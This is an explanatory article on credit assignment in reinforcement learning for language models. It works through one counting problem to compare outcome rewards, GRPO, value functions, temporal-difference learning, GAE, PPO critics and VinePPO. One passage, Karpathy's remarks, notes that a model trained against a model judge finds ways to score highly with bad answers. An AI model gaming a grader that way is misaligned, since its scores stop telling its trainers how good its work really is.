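# Intermediate evaluation during training: can a learning system judge its own progress before the outcome is known?

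## What does it mean to judge an attempt before it is finished?

In intermediate evaluation, a person or a program judges an unfinished attempt at a task, or a single step of it, before the result is known. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system tries a task, receives a number as its reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In many tasks the reward arrives only at the end, when a game is over or a program has run its tests. Researchers use intermediate evaluation to give the learner feedback sooner.

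Much recent work on the subject concerns language models. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counted 56 new methods between January 2024 and July 2026 for dividing credit for a language model's result among the steps the model took to reach it.

### One grade for a long solution

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems writes its solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next token based on the text so far, and training changes this rule. An *attempt* (also called a "rollout" or "trajectory") is one complete run from the problem to the final answer, and a *prefix* is whatever the model has written up to some point in that run.

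Suppose the problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 600 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. A model might start listing them (1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11), then abandon the list. It next counts 200 multiples of 3 and 120 multiples of 5, subtracts both from 600, and arrives at 280, which is wrong. It then rechecks its work, finds that it subtracted the 40 multiples of 15 twice, adds them back, and gets the correct answer, 320.

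A checking program compares 320 with the known answer and returns 1. If the model had stopped at 280, the program would have returned 0. A grade based only on the finished attempt is an *outcome reward*. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such rewards take few resources to produce and are easy to scale wherever an automatic checker exists, but they do not show which reasoning step caused the success or failure. Identifying that step is the problem of *credit assignment*.

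A four-step attempt is a toy example. Zhang estimates that an attempt at an easy school problem takes about 500 tokens and one at a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to more than 30,000. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. A single grade, right or wrong, covers every token in an attempt.

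### How GRPO spreads the grade

A widely used way of turning that grade into training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The trainer has the model attempt the same problem several times, checks every answer, and compares each attempt with the average of its group. In the simplest version, the credit for attempt *i* is its reward minus the group mean:

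$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Here *R* is the outcome reward, 0 or 1, and *G* is the number of attempts. The result estimates the *advantage*, meaning how much better things went than average under the current policy.

If the model makes 8 attempts and 2 succeed, the mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. GRPO gives every token in an attempt that attempt's number, and the training step then makes tokens with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely. So everything in the successful attempt gets +0.75, including the subtraction that led to 280 and the abandoned list. If a failed attempt counts the multiples correctly and then stops at 280, the correct counting gets −0.25.

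Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. *DeepSeekMath* did so from the start. For *k* successes in *G* attempts, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation as √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, which is 0.433 here, so the two credits become +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against the division, saying that it gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that uses only the difference from the mean. The division changes how much each problem counts relative to the others, but either way all the tokens of one attempt carry the same credit.

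This still teaches the system something because mistakes turn up more often in failures than in successes. Say that five of the six failed attempts stop at 280 and the sixth misreads the problem, while one of the two successes goes through 280 and the other allows for the overlap at once. Over the group, the wrong subtraction gets a total of 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.50, so training discourages it. The correct counting, which seven attempts share, gets 2 × 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = +0.25, so training encourages it. But if the second success had also passed through 280 before recovering, the wrong subtraction would have got +0.25, and this round of training would have encouraged the mistake. Such accidents average out over enough problems and groups, but that takes many attempts.

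Averaging also cannot help when all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, because each reward then equals the mean and every credit is 0. Bay and Yearick calculated that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. Among eight failures, one attempt may have come within a line of the answer and another may never have got started. The outcome reward gives both a 0, so a good judgement of the unfinished work would add information that the outcomes do not contain.

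### The straw and the lost chess piece

In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, complained that with outcome rewards "you're sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work for a minute and receive only a single number, which the trainer applies to everything the model did. Karpathy described about a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, of which three reach the right answer. Training makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the tokens from wrong turns. A person who had solved the problem would review which parts of the solution were good and which were bad, but Karpathy saw nothing in the language models of the time that did this.

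Karpathy calls reinforcement learning "terrible," but he considers the earlier practice of only imitating people worse. He also says that grading every step is not a simple fix, because partial credit is hard to automate and a model trained to score well with a model judge will find ways to get high scores for bad answers.

Others think more highly of learning from the final outcome alone. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was one of three researchers in a September 2026 discussion, Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to a Chinese-language report by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Millidge argued that a model learning by imitation must match every token of the example reasoning, most of which is noise, whereas reinforcement learning passes on only whether the answer was right, so the useful part of the signal stands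 out. This is a good reason to prefer one reliable bit to thousands of unreliable ones, but it leaves open whether a second reliable bit, halfway through the attempt, would be worth having.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks it would. In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever described the usual procedure much as Karpathy had: the model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions, produces a solution, and learns nothing at all until someone or something has graded it. Sutskever's remedy is a *value function*, which "lets you short-circuit the wait until the very end". In Zhang's notation this is

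$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s],$$

the reward to expect given the present state *s*. For a language model the state is the problem plus the prefix, and where the reward is 0 or 1 the value is simply the chance of success from there.

Sutskever's illustration comes from chess. A player who loses a piece does not need to finish the game to know that something went wrong, and that the moves leading up to the loss were probably bad as well. The same should hold for a model exploring a line of attack in mathematics or programming. If after a thousand steps it concludes that the direction is unpromising, the trainer could already penalise the decision, a thousand steps back, to take that direction. (Temporal-difference learning, which lets a learner train on changes in its own forecasts, makes this idea precise.)

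Chess is an easy case, though, because anyone can count the pieces, and the count is a fair guide to who will win. It misleads when a player sacrifices a piece to launch an attack, since the count falls while the chance of winning rises. A half-written proof has no similar count to judge it by. Sutskever acknowledged that a value function is more useful in some domains than in others, and that it would save time but not make anything possible that is impossible now.

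### What the judgement is about

"Good so far" can mean at least three different things, and the counting problem shows how they differ. The chances of success in the table are invented, but they start from the 2-in-8 record in the worked example.

| Step in the successful attempt | Correct? | Chance of success before and after | Progress | Credit under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11 | yes | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0 | +0.75 |
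| Counts 200 multiples of 3 and 120 of 5 | yes | 0.25 → 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Subtracts both and takes 280 for the answer | no | 0.50 → 0.20 | −0.30 | +0.75 |
| Adds back the 40 multiples of 15 and answers 320 | yes | 0.20 → 1.00 | +0.80 | +0.75 |

Whether a step is *correct* depends only on the mathematics. The abandoned list is correct because every number in it belongs there, but it is useless. Whether the attempt *will succeed* is a forecast that depends on which policy finishes it. A chance of 0.20 after the wrong subtraction means that this policy catches the mistake one time in five. A step *helps* if it raises that chance, and the change in the chance is called *progress*.

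When a model writes text, adding a token to a prefix leads to exactly one new prefix, so the token's advantage, or progress, is the value after it minus the value before it. Adding up these differences over a whole attempt makes the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus the starting value, here 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. GRPO computes the same number, using the group mean in place of the starting value, but it assigns the whole total to each step instead of a share. Much of the work on intermediate evaluation tries to find each step's share.

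Papers do not always keep these meanings separate. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) clearly distinguishes a process reward model, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will be correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses "process reward model" in the same sense but notes that other papers use it for a model that predicts success. Setlur and colleagues, as described in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), reward each step by how much it improves a separate reference policy's chances of success. Readers should therefore check which quantity the experimenters rewarded before interpreting a claim that "process rewards" work.

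### Who does the judging

A *learned value function* is a network that predicts the reward still to come. Trainers usually run it alongside the policy, where it is called a *critic*, and it learns from the policy's own attempts. Once trained, it quickly produces a prediction at every token. It most naturally estimates the chance of success, and subtracting each prediction from the next gives a measure of progress.

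A *separate grader of steps* is most often a *process reward model*, or PRM, and training a policy on its grades is *process supervision*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes a common arrangement in which the grader learns to mark the end of each reasoning step +1 for correct, 0 for neutral or −1 for incorrect. The book warns that these labels show whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. *DeepSeekMath* trains the policy on such grades by putting them on a common scale, then crediting each token with the sum of the grades for its own step and all later ones. A general-purpose language model can also serve as the grader if prompted to assess the progress of a student's partial solution.

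*Sampled continuations* need no trained judge. The trainer stops at a prefix, has the policy finish the solution *N* times, and counts the *K* finishes that reach the right answer. The ratio K/N estimates the chance of success. This measures the chance directly, but a small sample gives a rough estimate, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns against treating the ratio as the true chance. With 8 continuations and a true chance of one half, the typical error is about 0.18, which is larger than the progress most single steps could make. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes 625 continuations per prefix. The method also needs an answer to check against, and it cannot show that a step is correct, because the policy may recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one.

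Finally, there is *the model's own statement*. Partway through an attempt, the model outputs an estimate of how likely it is to succeed, or a judgment of whether its last step is sound, whether or not it was asked to. The statement can be about any of the three things in the table, and it takes only a few more tokens.

Only this last source is self-assessment in the strict sense, where the system doing the task judges its own attempt from the information it has, without seeing the outcome. A process reward model is a separate evaluator. Sampled continuations reveal a good deal about the policy, but the trainer marks them against an answer key and counts the successes. The critic is harder to classify. Engineers sometimes build it on the same underlying network as the policy, so that it draws on the same internal state, and one could call its forecast the system's own. But the forecast goes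 to the training algorithm and never appears in what the policy writes, and a policy can have an excellent critic while its own remarks about its progress are worthless. It seems better to treat the critic as closely related to self-assessment than as an example of it.

None of these judgements, including the model's own, automatically measures what a step contributed. Zhang classes critics, process reward models and model judges as proxies until someone has checked them against real continuations or against what happens when a different step replaces the original.

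### Progress in an attempt and progress in training

People who train models also speak of progress when a model gets better over a training run. They pause the training, test the model on problems it has not seen, and find that it solves 40% of them where it used to solve 25%. Intermediate evaluation concerns progress within a single attempt, which can happen without any change to the model's policy. A model whose training ended months ago still progresses from a 0.25 chance of success to a finished answer as it works through a problem.

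As training improves the policy, the value of a given prefix changes. A model that has learned to look out for double subtraction may recover from 280 nine times in ten instead of one in five, and a forecast of 0.20 that was accurate at the start of the run would then be far too low. The subtraction is still wrong, so a grader of correctness can keep its labels for the whole run, while a value function has to keep learning from the current policy's attempts.

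## How does a value function let a learner learn before the outcome is known?

The learner has to use its own attempts to estimate the chance that a half-written solution will succeed, while the policy that makes those attempts keeps changing. In the standard method, which is decades older than language models, the learner corrects each forecast of the outcome using the next forecast, and uses the size of the correction to judge the step between them.

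*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) cites Marvin Minsky's 1961 work for the term "credit assignment problem". Suppose a million decisions go into winning a game of chess. Giving each a millionth of the credit can work if the decisions are nearly independent, but in chess most of them matter only in combination, and learning this way would take impossibly long. Alternatively, the learner can find out which situations usually come before a reward and treat reaching one of them as a small reward. A checkers program was already doing something similar by 1961.

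### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that learned to play on an IBM 704 computer. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force against a capable opponent. The score was a weighted sum of board features, such as the difference in pieces and how freely each side could move, and the program learned by finding good weights.

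To learn how much weight to give each feature of a position, Samuel's program saved the score of each position it met in play. At its next turn it computed a new score by looking ahead from the new position, and subtracted the old score from it. Samuel called the difference *delta*. A positive delta suggested that the old position had been better than its score, so over time the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in favour of such positions and less to those that had counted against them. A negative delta had the opposite effect. The program could therefore learn something at almost every move, without waiting for the game to end.

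Samuel argued that a scoring rule can be corrected with its own scores because looking ahead makes a crude rule more reliable. If a rule mostly counts pieces, its score won't reflect a capture that is two moves away, but it will reflect the loss when the rule is applied after the capture. Samuel was trying to make the score of the present position match the score at the end of the most likely line of play. A rule that did this perfectly would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

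After 28 practice games the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", though its learning was erratic. One cause was a rule that ignored small deltas, which gave credit to positions that allowed a spectacular move instead of to the quiet moves that had prepared it. To correct this, Samuel had the program keep an older position in memory until the delta had grown large enough to count, and then adjust the weights for that older position. He admitted that the program could now assign credit too early in the game instead of too late.

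More seriously, the scheme could not correct a rule that gives every position the same score, because such a rule produces a delta of zero everywhere. Samuel conceded in a footnote that the program might end up counting the squares on the board. To prevent this, he fixed the weight on the piece difference by hand. Game results had some influence, because a learning copy of the program played against a fixed copy, and after three losses a separate routine set the learner's heaviest weight to zero. But no result corrected the score of a final position. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, pointed out that the learned features could still cancel the fixed one, and that Samuel had seen the program get worse during long stretches of self-play.

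### A forecast that corrects a forecast

Richard Sutton gave the idea a general form and a name, *temporal-difference* (TD) learning. In his example, a weather forecaster estimates every day how likely it is to rain on Saturday. The estimate is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday, then moves all the week's forecasts towards 100% if it rained or 0% if it stayed dry. A TD learner updates on Tuesday, moving its forecast for days that look like Monday towards 75%. If it moves a tenth of the way, 50% becomes 52.5%. With the same step size, the conventional learner would end up at 55% if it rained or 45% if it stayed dry.

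Tuesday's forecast can be a better target than Saturday's actual weather for correcting an earlier forecast, even though Tuesday's forecast may be wrong. Sutton explains why with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. One day the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A learner that uses only the final result will rate the unfamiliar position as a winning one. A TD learner will give it close to a 10% chance of winning, which is more sensible because the position led to one that usually loses, and the lucky escape came later.

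Sutton also gives a case in which the TD learner does worse. Suppose the bad position always wins when the unfamiliar one comes before it and loses otherwise. The final result is then a better training target for the unfamiliar position than the forecast made at the bad one. TD learning works best when the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. A language model's state includes the whole prefix, so in principle nothing is missing, but a network may still give similar values to two prefixes that differ in one important detail.

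To test the idea, Sutton used a random walk. A marker starts in the middle of five positions and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row at one end. From each position, the learner predicts the chance that the marker will leave on the right. The correct answers are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared learners that differed in one setting, λ (lambda), which controls how far back a change in the forecast reaches. With λ = 0, the change corrects only the forecast just before it. With λ = 1, it corrects all the earlier forecasts equally, which amounts to learning from the final result. For values in between, the correction is multiplied by λ with each step back.

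When the learners went over the same ten walks until their forecasts settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error and λ = 1, which learns from the final result, gave the largest. When they saw each training set only once, λ = 1 was again the worst, but the best setting was about 0.3, because λ = 0 carries information about a result back only one position per walk.

This is surprising because the λ = 1 method fits the training results as closely as possible. But the method that best fits past walks may not best forecast new ones. Sutton proved that repeated training with λ = 0 leads to the forecasts that would be exactly right if the observed frequencies of moves between positions were the true ones. In the board game, suppose ten games have passed through the bad position, and the only one that ended in a win was the one that came through the unfamiliar position. Averaging results gives the unfamiliar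 position a value of 100%, while TD learning gives it 10%. The proof assumes that forecasts are weighted sums of features and that the next state depends only on the present one, so it does not extend to neural networks.

### One failed attempt, step by step

Reinforcement learning adds actions to this picture, along with rewards that may arrive on the way. Alongside V(s), the reward to expect from state *s*, it uses Q(s, a), the total to expect if the learner first takes action *a* and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference between them:

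$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The *temporal-difference error* compares two neighbouring values:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here *r* is the reward for the step and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then moves its old estimate a small fraction α of the way towards the new one:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

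Suppose the policy now solves the counting problem half the time. On this attempt it counts the multiples correctly, subtracts both groups to get 280, and gives that as its answer without checking. The values below are invented, and there is no discount (γ = 1).

| Step | Value before | Value after | Reward | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts 200 multiples of 3 and 120 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.1 |
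| Subtracts both and gets 280 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Answers 280 | 0.2 | 0 (finished) | 0 | −0.2 |

The errors add up to −0.5, the same value the simplest version of GRPO would give to every token if half of the group succeeded. Here the largest negative error falls on the second step, where the attempt went wrong. The last step also gets a negative error, because the policy had a one-in-five chance of catching the mistake and didn't catch it. The learner can compute the −0.4 as soon as the model has written 280, before it gives an answer.

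With α = 0.1, the update changes the three values from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.51, 0.56 and 0.18. The estimate at the start has therefore gone up after a failure, whereas learning directly from the result would have lowered it to 0.45. The failure affects the starting value later, because the next time an attempt gets past the counting step, the learner will compare the starting value with 0.56 instead of 0.6. The same delay slowed the λ = 0 learner when it saw each random walk only once.

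### The actor and the critic

These updates improve only the forecasts. *Actor-critic* training uses the forecasts to improve the policy as well. The policy is the "actor", and the critic supplies the values. The general formula for the direction in which to change the policy, which Schulman and colleagues take as their starting point, is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

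The part after Ψ (psi) is the change to the policy's weights θ that would make action *a* more likely in state *s*. Ψ is the credit for that action. Its size determines how strongly the change applies, and its sign determines whether the action becomes more or less likely. The credit could be the total reward of the attempt, the reward after the action, or that reward minus a baseline. It could also be Q, the advantage or the TD error. If the values are exact, all of these choices give the same direction on average, but some fluctuate much more from one attempt to the next. Schulman and colleagues note that using the advantage gives nearly the smallest possible fluctuation. The advantage is positive exactly when an action is better than the policy's usual behaviour, so each step makes better-than-usual actions more likely and worse-than-usual ones less likely.

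In each round of training, the current policy makes a batch of attempts. The critic estimates a value at every state, and the trainer uses these values and the rewards to compute credits. The trainer then updates the policy according to the credits, while the critic learns from the same attempts to forecast better. With the TD errors as credits, the failed attempt above makes the policy more likely to count the multiples and less likely to subtract both groups or to answer 280 without checking it.

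The policy and the critic depend on each other. When the policy changes, the critic's old values go out of date, and when the values are wrong, the policy's actions get the wrong credit. Wrong values matter more when the trainer relies more on the critic.

### How far ahead to look

A TD error is only as good as the two values in it. For the counting step, the trainer could instead wait for one more step and compare 0.2 with 0.5, for a credit of −0.3. Or it could wait until the end and compare the actual result, 0, with 0.5, for a credit of −0.5. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed and used to train simulated robots, takes a weighted average of all such comparisons. The average simplifies to a sum of the present TD error and the later ones, each with a smaller weight than the one before:

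$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The setting λ has much the same role as in Sutton's random walk. There it spread each error back over earlier forecasts, and here it gathers later errors into the credit for an earlier action. For the counting step with λ = 0.95, the sum is

$$0.1 + 0.95 \times (-0.4) + 0.9025 \times (-0.2) \approx -0.46$$

The credits for all three steps are:

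| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the multiples | +0.1 | −0.15 | −0.46 | −0.5 |
| Subtracts both | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.59 | −0.6 |
| Answers 280 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The counting was correct and helpful, yet its credit turns negative once λ exceeds about 0.22. A high λ looks worse in this one attempt than it does over many. If the value of 0.6 is right, 60% of the attempts that pass through the correct counting succeed. With λ = 1, the counting step gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 in those attempts and −0.5 in the other 40%, so its average credit is +0.1, the same as with λ = 0.

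The problem with λ = 1 is *variance*, the noise around that average. Each attempt gives an estimate of +0.5 or −0.5, when the true advantage is +0.1. It takes about 24 attempts to bring the typical error of the average down to 0.1, which is still as large as the advantage itself.

The drawback of λ = 0 is *bias*, an error that does not average out. Suppose the critic gives the correct counting a value of 0.3 instead of 0.6. With λ = 0, the counting step gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on every attempt, so the policy learns to avoid it however many attempts the trainer collects. With λ = 1, the average is still +0.1, because the credit for that step does not depend on the mistaken value. With λ = 0.95, the average is +0.085 if the critic's other values are right. The first TD error is 0.3 too low and the next is 0.3 too high, so adding the next with a weight of 0.95 cancels 95% of the mistake.

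In an attempt of three steps, λ = 0.95 removes little of the noise. It removes more in long attempts, because a TD error 100 steps later has a weight of only 0.6%. But the final result then has little direct effect on the early steps, and influences them mainly through the critic's values. When a language model writes thousands of tokens, training therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of those values.

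Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance. More data can reduce variance, but a biased estimate may lead training to a policy that even small changes could improve. In their experience the best λ was well below the best γ, and they suggest this is because a λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is wrong, while a γ below 1 does so even when the critic is perfect. Using GAE and a limit on how far each update could move the networks, they trained simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run, and a two-legged one to stand up from the ground. The two-legged tasks took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time.

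### What the forecasts rest on

In the failed attempt, the first two TD errors compare one estimate with another, and only the third involves the actual result. If the critic gave every unfinished attempt a value of 0.5, all the errors before the last step would be zero, as with Samuel's useless scoring rules. The difference is that Sutton's method pulls the last forecast towards the result, and later attempts carry the correction back to earlier states. Real outcomes anchor the whole chain of forecasts. (Sutton does mention promising early results from a simplified version of Samuel's method that also lacked this anchor, so a program can sometimes learn to play well without it.)

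Learning one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*. Sutton thought bootstrapping might be the source of TD learning's efficiency, but also that it made the methods hard to analyse and trust. Suppose the critic mistakenly gives the prefix ending in 280 a value of 0.7 instead of 0.2. The wrong subtraction now has a TD error of +0.1, so the policy learns to make it more often. With α = 0.1, the update also raises the value of the preceding prefix from 0.6 to 0.61, and later attempts will pass some of this increase back to the start.

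The wrong answer then produces an error of −0.7 at the last step, which lowers the mistaken value to 0.63. If the policy kept returning to this prefix, and its real chance of recovering stayed at 0.2, the gap between the estimate and the truth would halve about every seven visits. But a language model seldom writes the same long prefix twice, so the critic has to generalize from each prefix to similar ones. Until it does, the policy keeps training on the wrong credit.

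TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, shows how well bootstrapping can work when real outcomes are plentiful. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that took in a board position and estimated the chances of a single or double win for each side. The program had no separate policy. After each roll, it scored the positions its legal moves would lead to and played the move with the best expected result. It played both sides of every game and adjusted its network after every move, using the change from one estimate to the next. At the end of the game, it used the actual result in place of the next estimate.

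The network started with random weights, so it played randomly at first. Games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting an opponent's exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version that saw only the raw positions was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from the recorded games of experts and used features he had designed by hand. Adding those features to the TD network made it better than any previous program. Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games against world-class players. Version 2.1, which had more training and a short look-ahead search, lost by one point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie.

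This is strong evidence that a learner's own forecasts can develop from nothing into expert judgement. It is weaker evidence that TD learning was the reason, because Neurogammon differed from TD-Gammon in the games it learned from as well as in how it learned. Backgammon also suits the method because the dice lead even a poor player into a wide variety of positions, and a computer can finish games quickly enough to make 200,000 real outcomes practical.

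### Credit without bootstrapping

A trainer can also give credit for changes in a forecast without bootstrapping the forecast. RUDDER ("return decomposition for delayed rewards") does this by first training a network to process an attempt step by step and predict its *return*, or total reward, using the actual returns of finished attempts as targets. It then gives each step a reward based on how much that step changed the prediction, instead of giving a single reward at the end.

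If the network's predictions for the failed attempt were 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the three steps would get rewards of +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, the same as the TD errors. Unlike TD learning, the network's training never uses one prediction as the target for another, so a mistaken value for the 280 prefix does not raise the value of the prefix before it. Because each step gets its reward immediately, the learner that trains the policy does not have to connect an action with a result thousands of steps away.

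The prediction network still has to learn that connection, and only from noisy results. In the board game, it would begin by rating the unfamiliar position as a win. With too few finished attempts, it may also credit a step that only coincided with success. RUDDER avoids one source of bias, but it needs enough successes and failures to tell the useful steps from the rest.

### A reward ten years away

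In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel asked Sutton about the extreme case of a startup founder who might wait ten years for a billion-dollar payout. People in this position manage to set themselves intermediate goals and work towards them, and Patel wanted to know how an AI could do the same.

Sutton replied that this is "something we know very well", and that it is based on temporal-difference learning. Like Sutskever, he used chess as the example. Taking a piece raises the player's forecast of winning, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to it. Likewise, when a founder makes progress, the long-term goal seems more likely, and this increase "rewards the steps along the way".

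A value function explains how a distant goal can reward a founder's action today if the founder already has a reasonable forecast of success, but it doesn't explain where that forecast comes from. TD-Gammon learned its forecasts from the results of 200,000 games, while a founder may see the outcome of one or two companies in a lifetime. Intermediate events such as winning a customer help only if the founder knows how much they improve the chances of success. The founder has to get that knowledge from other experience, such as earlier jobs or other people's companies, and apply it to a situation that nobody has been in before.

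Sutton did not think AI researchers knew how to make a system do this reliably. Later in the interview, he said that good performance depends on generalizing well from one state to another, and added, "We don't have any methods that are good at that." Patel objected that language models had progressed from simple addition to Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that nobody knows what such models have seen in training, and that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the training problems but does nothing to favour one that generalizes well.

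## Why did language model training drop value functions, and are they coming back?

For several years, most reinforcement learning on language models used a critic. The critic was part of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and other researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. Early systems that learned from human feedback relied mainly on PPO, as Wei, Pu and colleagues recount in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026). Then DeepSeek-R1 did very well with GRPO, which has no critic, and developers of open models largely gave up critics, saying that they took too much memory, complicated training and gave unreliable values. In 2026, several groups brought critics back in new forms.

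### A second network as large as the first

To build a critic, the trainer usually copies the language model and replaces its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. One pass over an attempt then gives a value at every token. The trainer trains the critic to bring these values closer to the attempt's final reward. It also uses the values to compute each token's advantage by generalized advantage estimation.

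PPO also limits how far one round of training can move the policy. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and Â is its estimated advantage, PPO tries to increase

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

With ε = 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further. GRPO keeps this limit and changes only how the advantage is estimated.

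Training a critic takes a lot of memory and computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the critic's memory at 112 GB, including the records the optimizer keeps. That doubles the total memory needed and is more than one of the 80 GB processors they used could hold. The critic also has to process every attempt and be trained itself. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that it is odd for language models to be trained without critics by default, since critics dominate elsewhere in reinforcement learning because training without them is so noisy.

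Rewards are also sparser than in many older applications. A simulated robot can receive a reward at every step for moving forward, but a critic for mathematical reasoning has to learn the values of thousands of different prefixes from a single reward of 0 or 1.

### Testing critics against real continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how accurate the critic's values were. They used PPO to train two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The critics scored well on the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in true value that the estimates account for. Their scores were between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

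The researchers estimated the true value of each partial solution by having the policy finish it 256 times and measuring how often it succeeded, which leaves a typical error of at most 0.03. For the 7B model on MATH, they counted the critic's estimate as correct if it came within 0.05 of this success rate. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%. It often rated nearly hopeless partial solutions as good and good ones as hopeless. It was also less accurate towards the end of a solution, and the researchers suspect this is because early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory there.

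They also sampled five next steps from the same starting point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The critic's accuracy was close to that for most of training and improved only slightly.

A critic can explain most of the variance in the chance of success and still rank next steps poorly, if its estimates mainly reflect how hard each problem is. Suppose half the problems have a 0.9 chance of success and half have 0.1, while the choice of next step moves the chance by 0.05 either way. The variance between problems is 0.16, and the variance between steps is 0.0025. A critic that estimated only the difficulty of each problem would explain 98% of the variance but rank next steps no better than random guessing. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps change the chance of success very little.

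VinePPO replaces the critic with sampled continuations, nine from the end of each reasoning step. It uses them to estimate how much progress the step made, and every token in the step gets that estimate as its credit. An earlier method for simulated robots did something similar, but it needed a simulator that could return to an intermediate state, and few simulators can do that. With text, the trainer only has to feed the prefix back into the model.

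In a solution that found the vertex of a parabola, the two steps that completed the square got credits of +0.2 and +0.5, and the other six steps got 0. In another, two routine steps in adding fractions got −0.3 and +0.4, although neither was a mistake or an insight. Credits like these may be partly noise, because the difference between two values near one half has a typical error of 0.24 when each value is estimated from nine continuations.

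VinePPO gave higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods in the comparison, for both models and on both datasets. The gap was wider on MATH, where PPO brought the 7B model to 42.8%. VinePPO samples nine extra continuations per step just to estimate values, so an attempt with ten steps needs about 90. Each update took 583 seconds instead of PPO's 312 for the 7B model, and 380 instead of 80 for the 1.1B model. But the 7B model needed 2.8 times fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy, so it got there in about two-thirds of the time. The 1.1B model got there in about a third of the time. Cutting the continuations per step to three or one lowered the 1.1B model's accuracy and did not save time overall.

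The PPO in this comparison made little use of the critic's estimates for individual steps, because it was tuned to λ = 1, the best setting found, where the critic can only reduce noise. VinePPO scores each step by subtracting the value before it from the value after it, which works only if those values are accurate. The experiment is good evidence that accurate values help and that these critics' values were not accurate.

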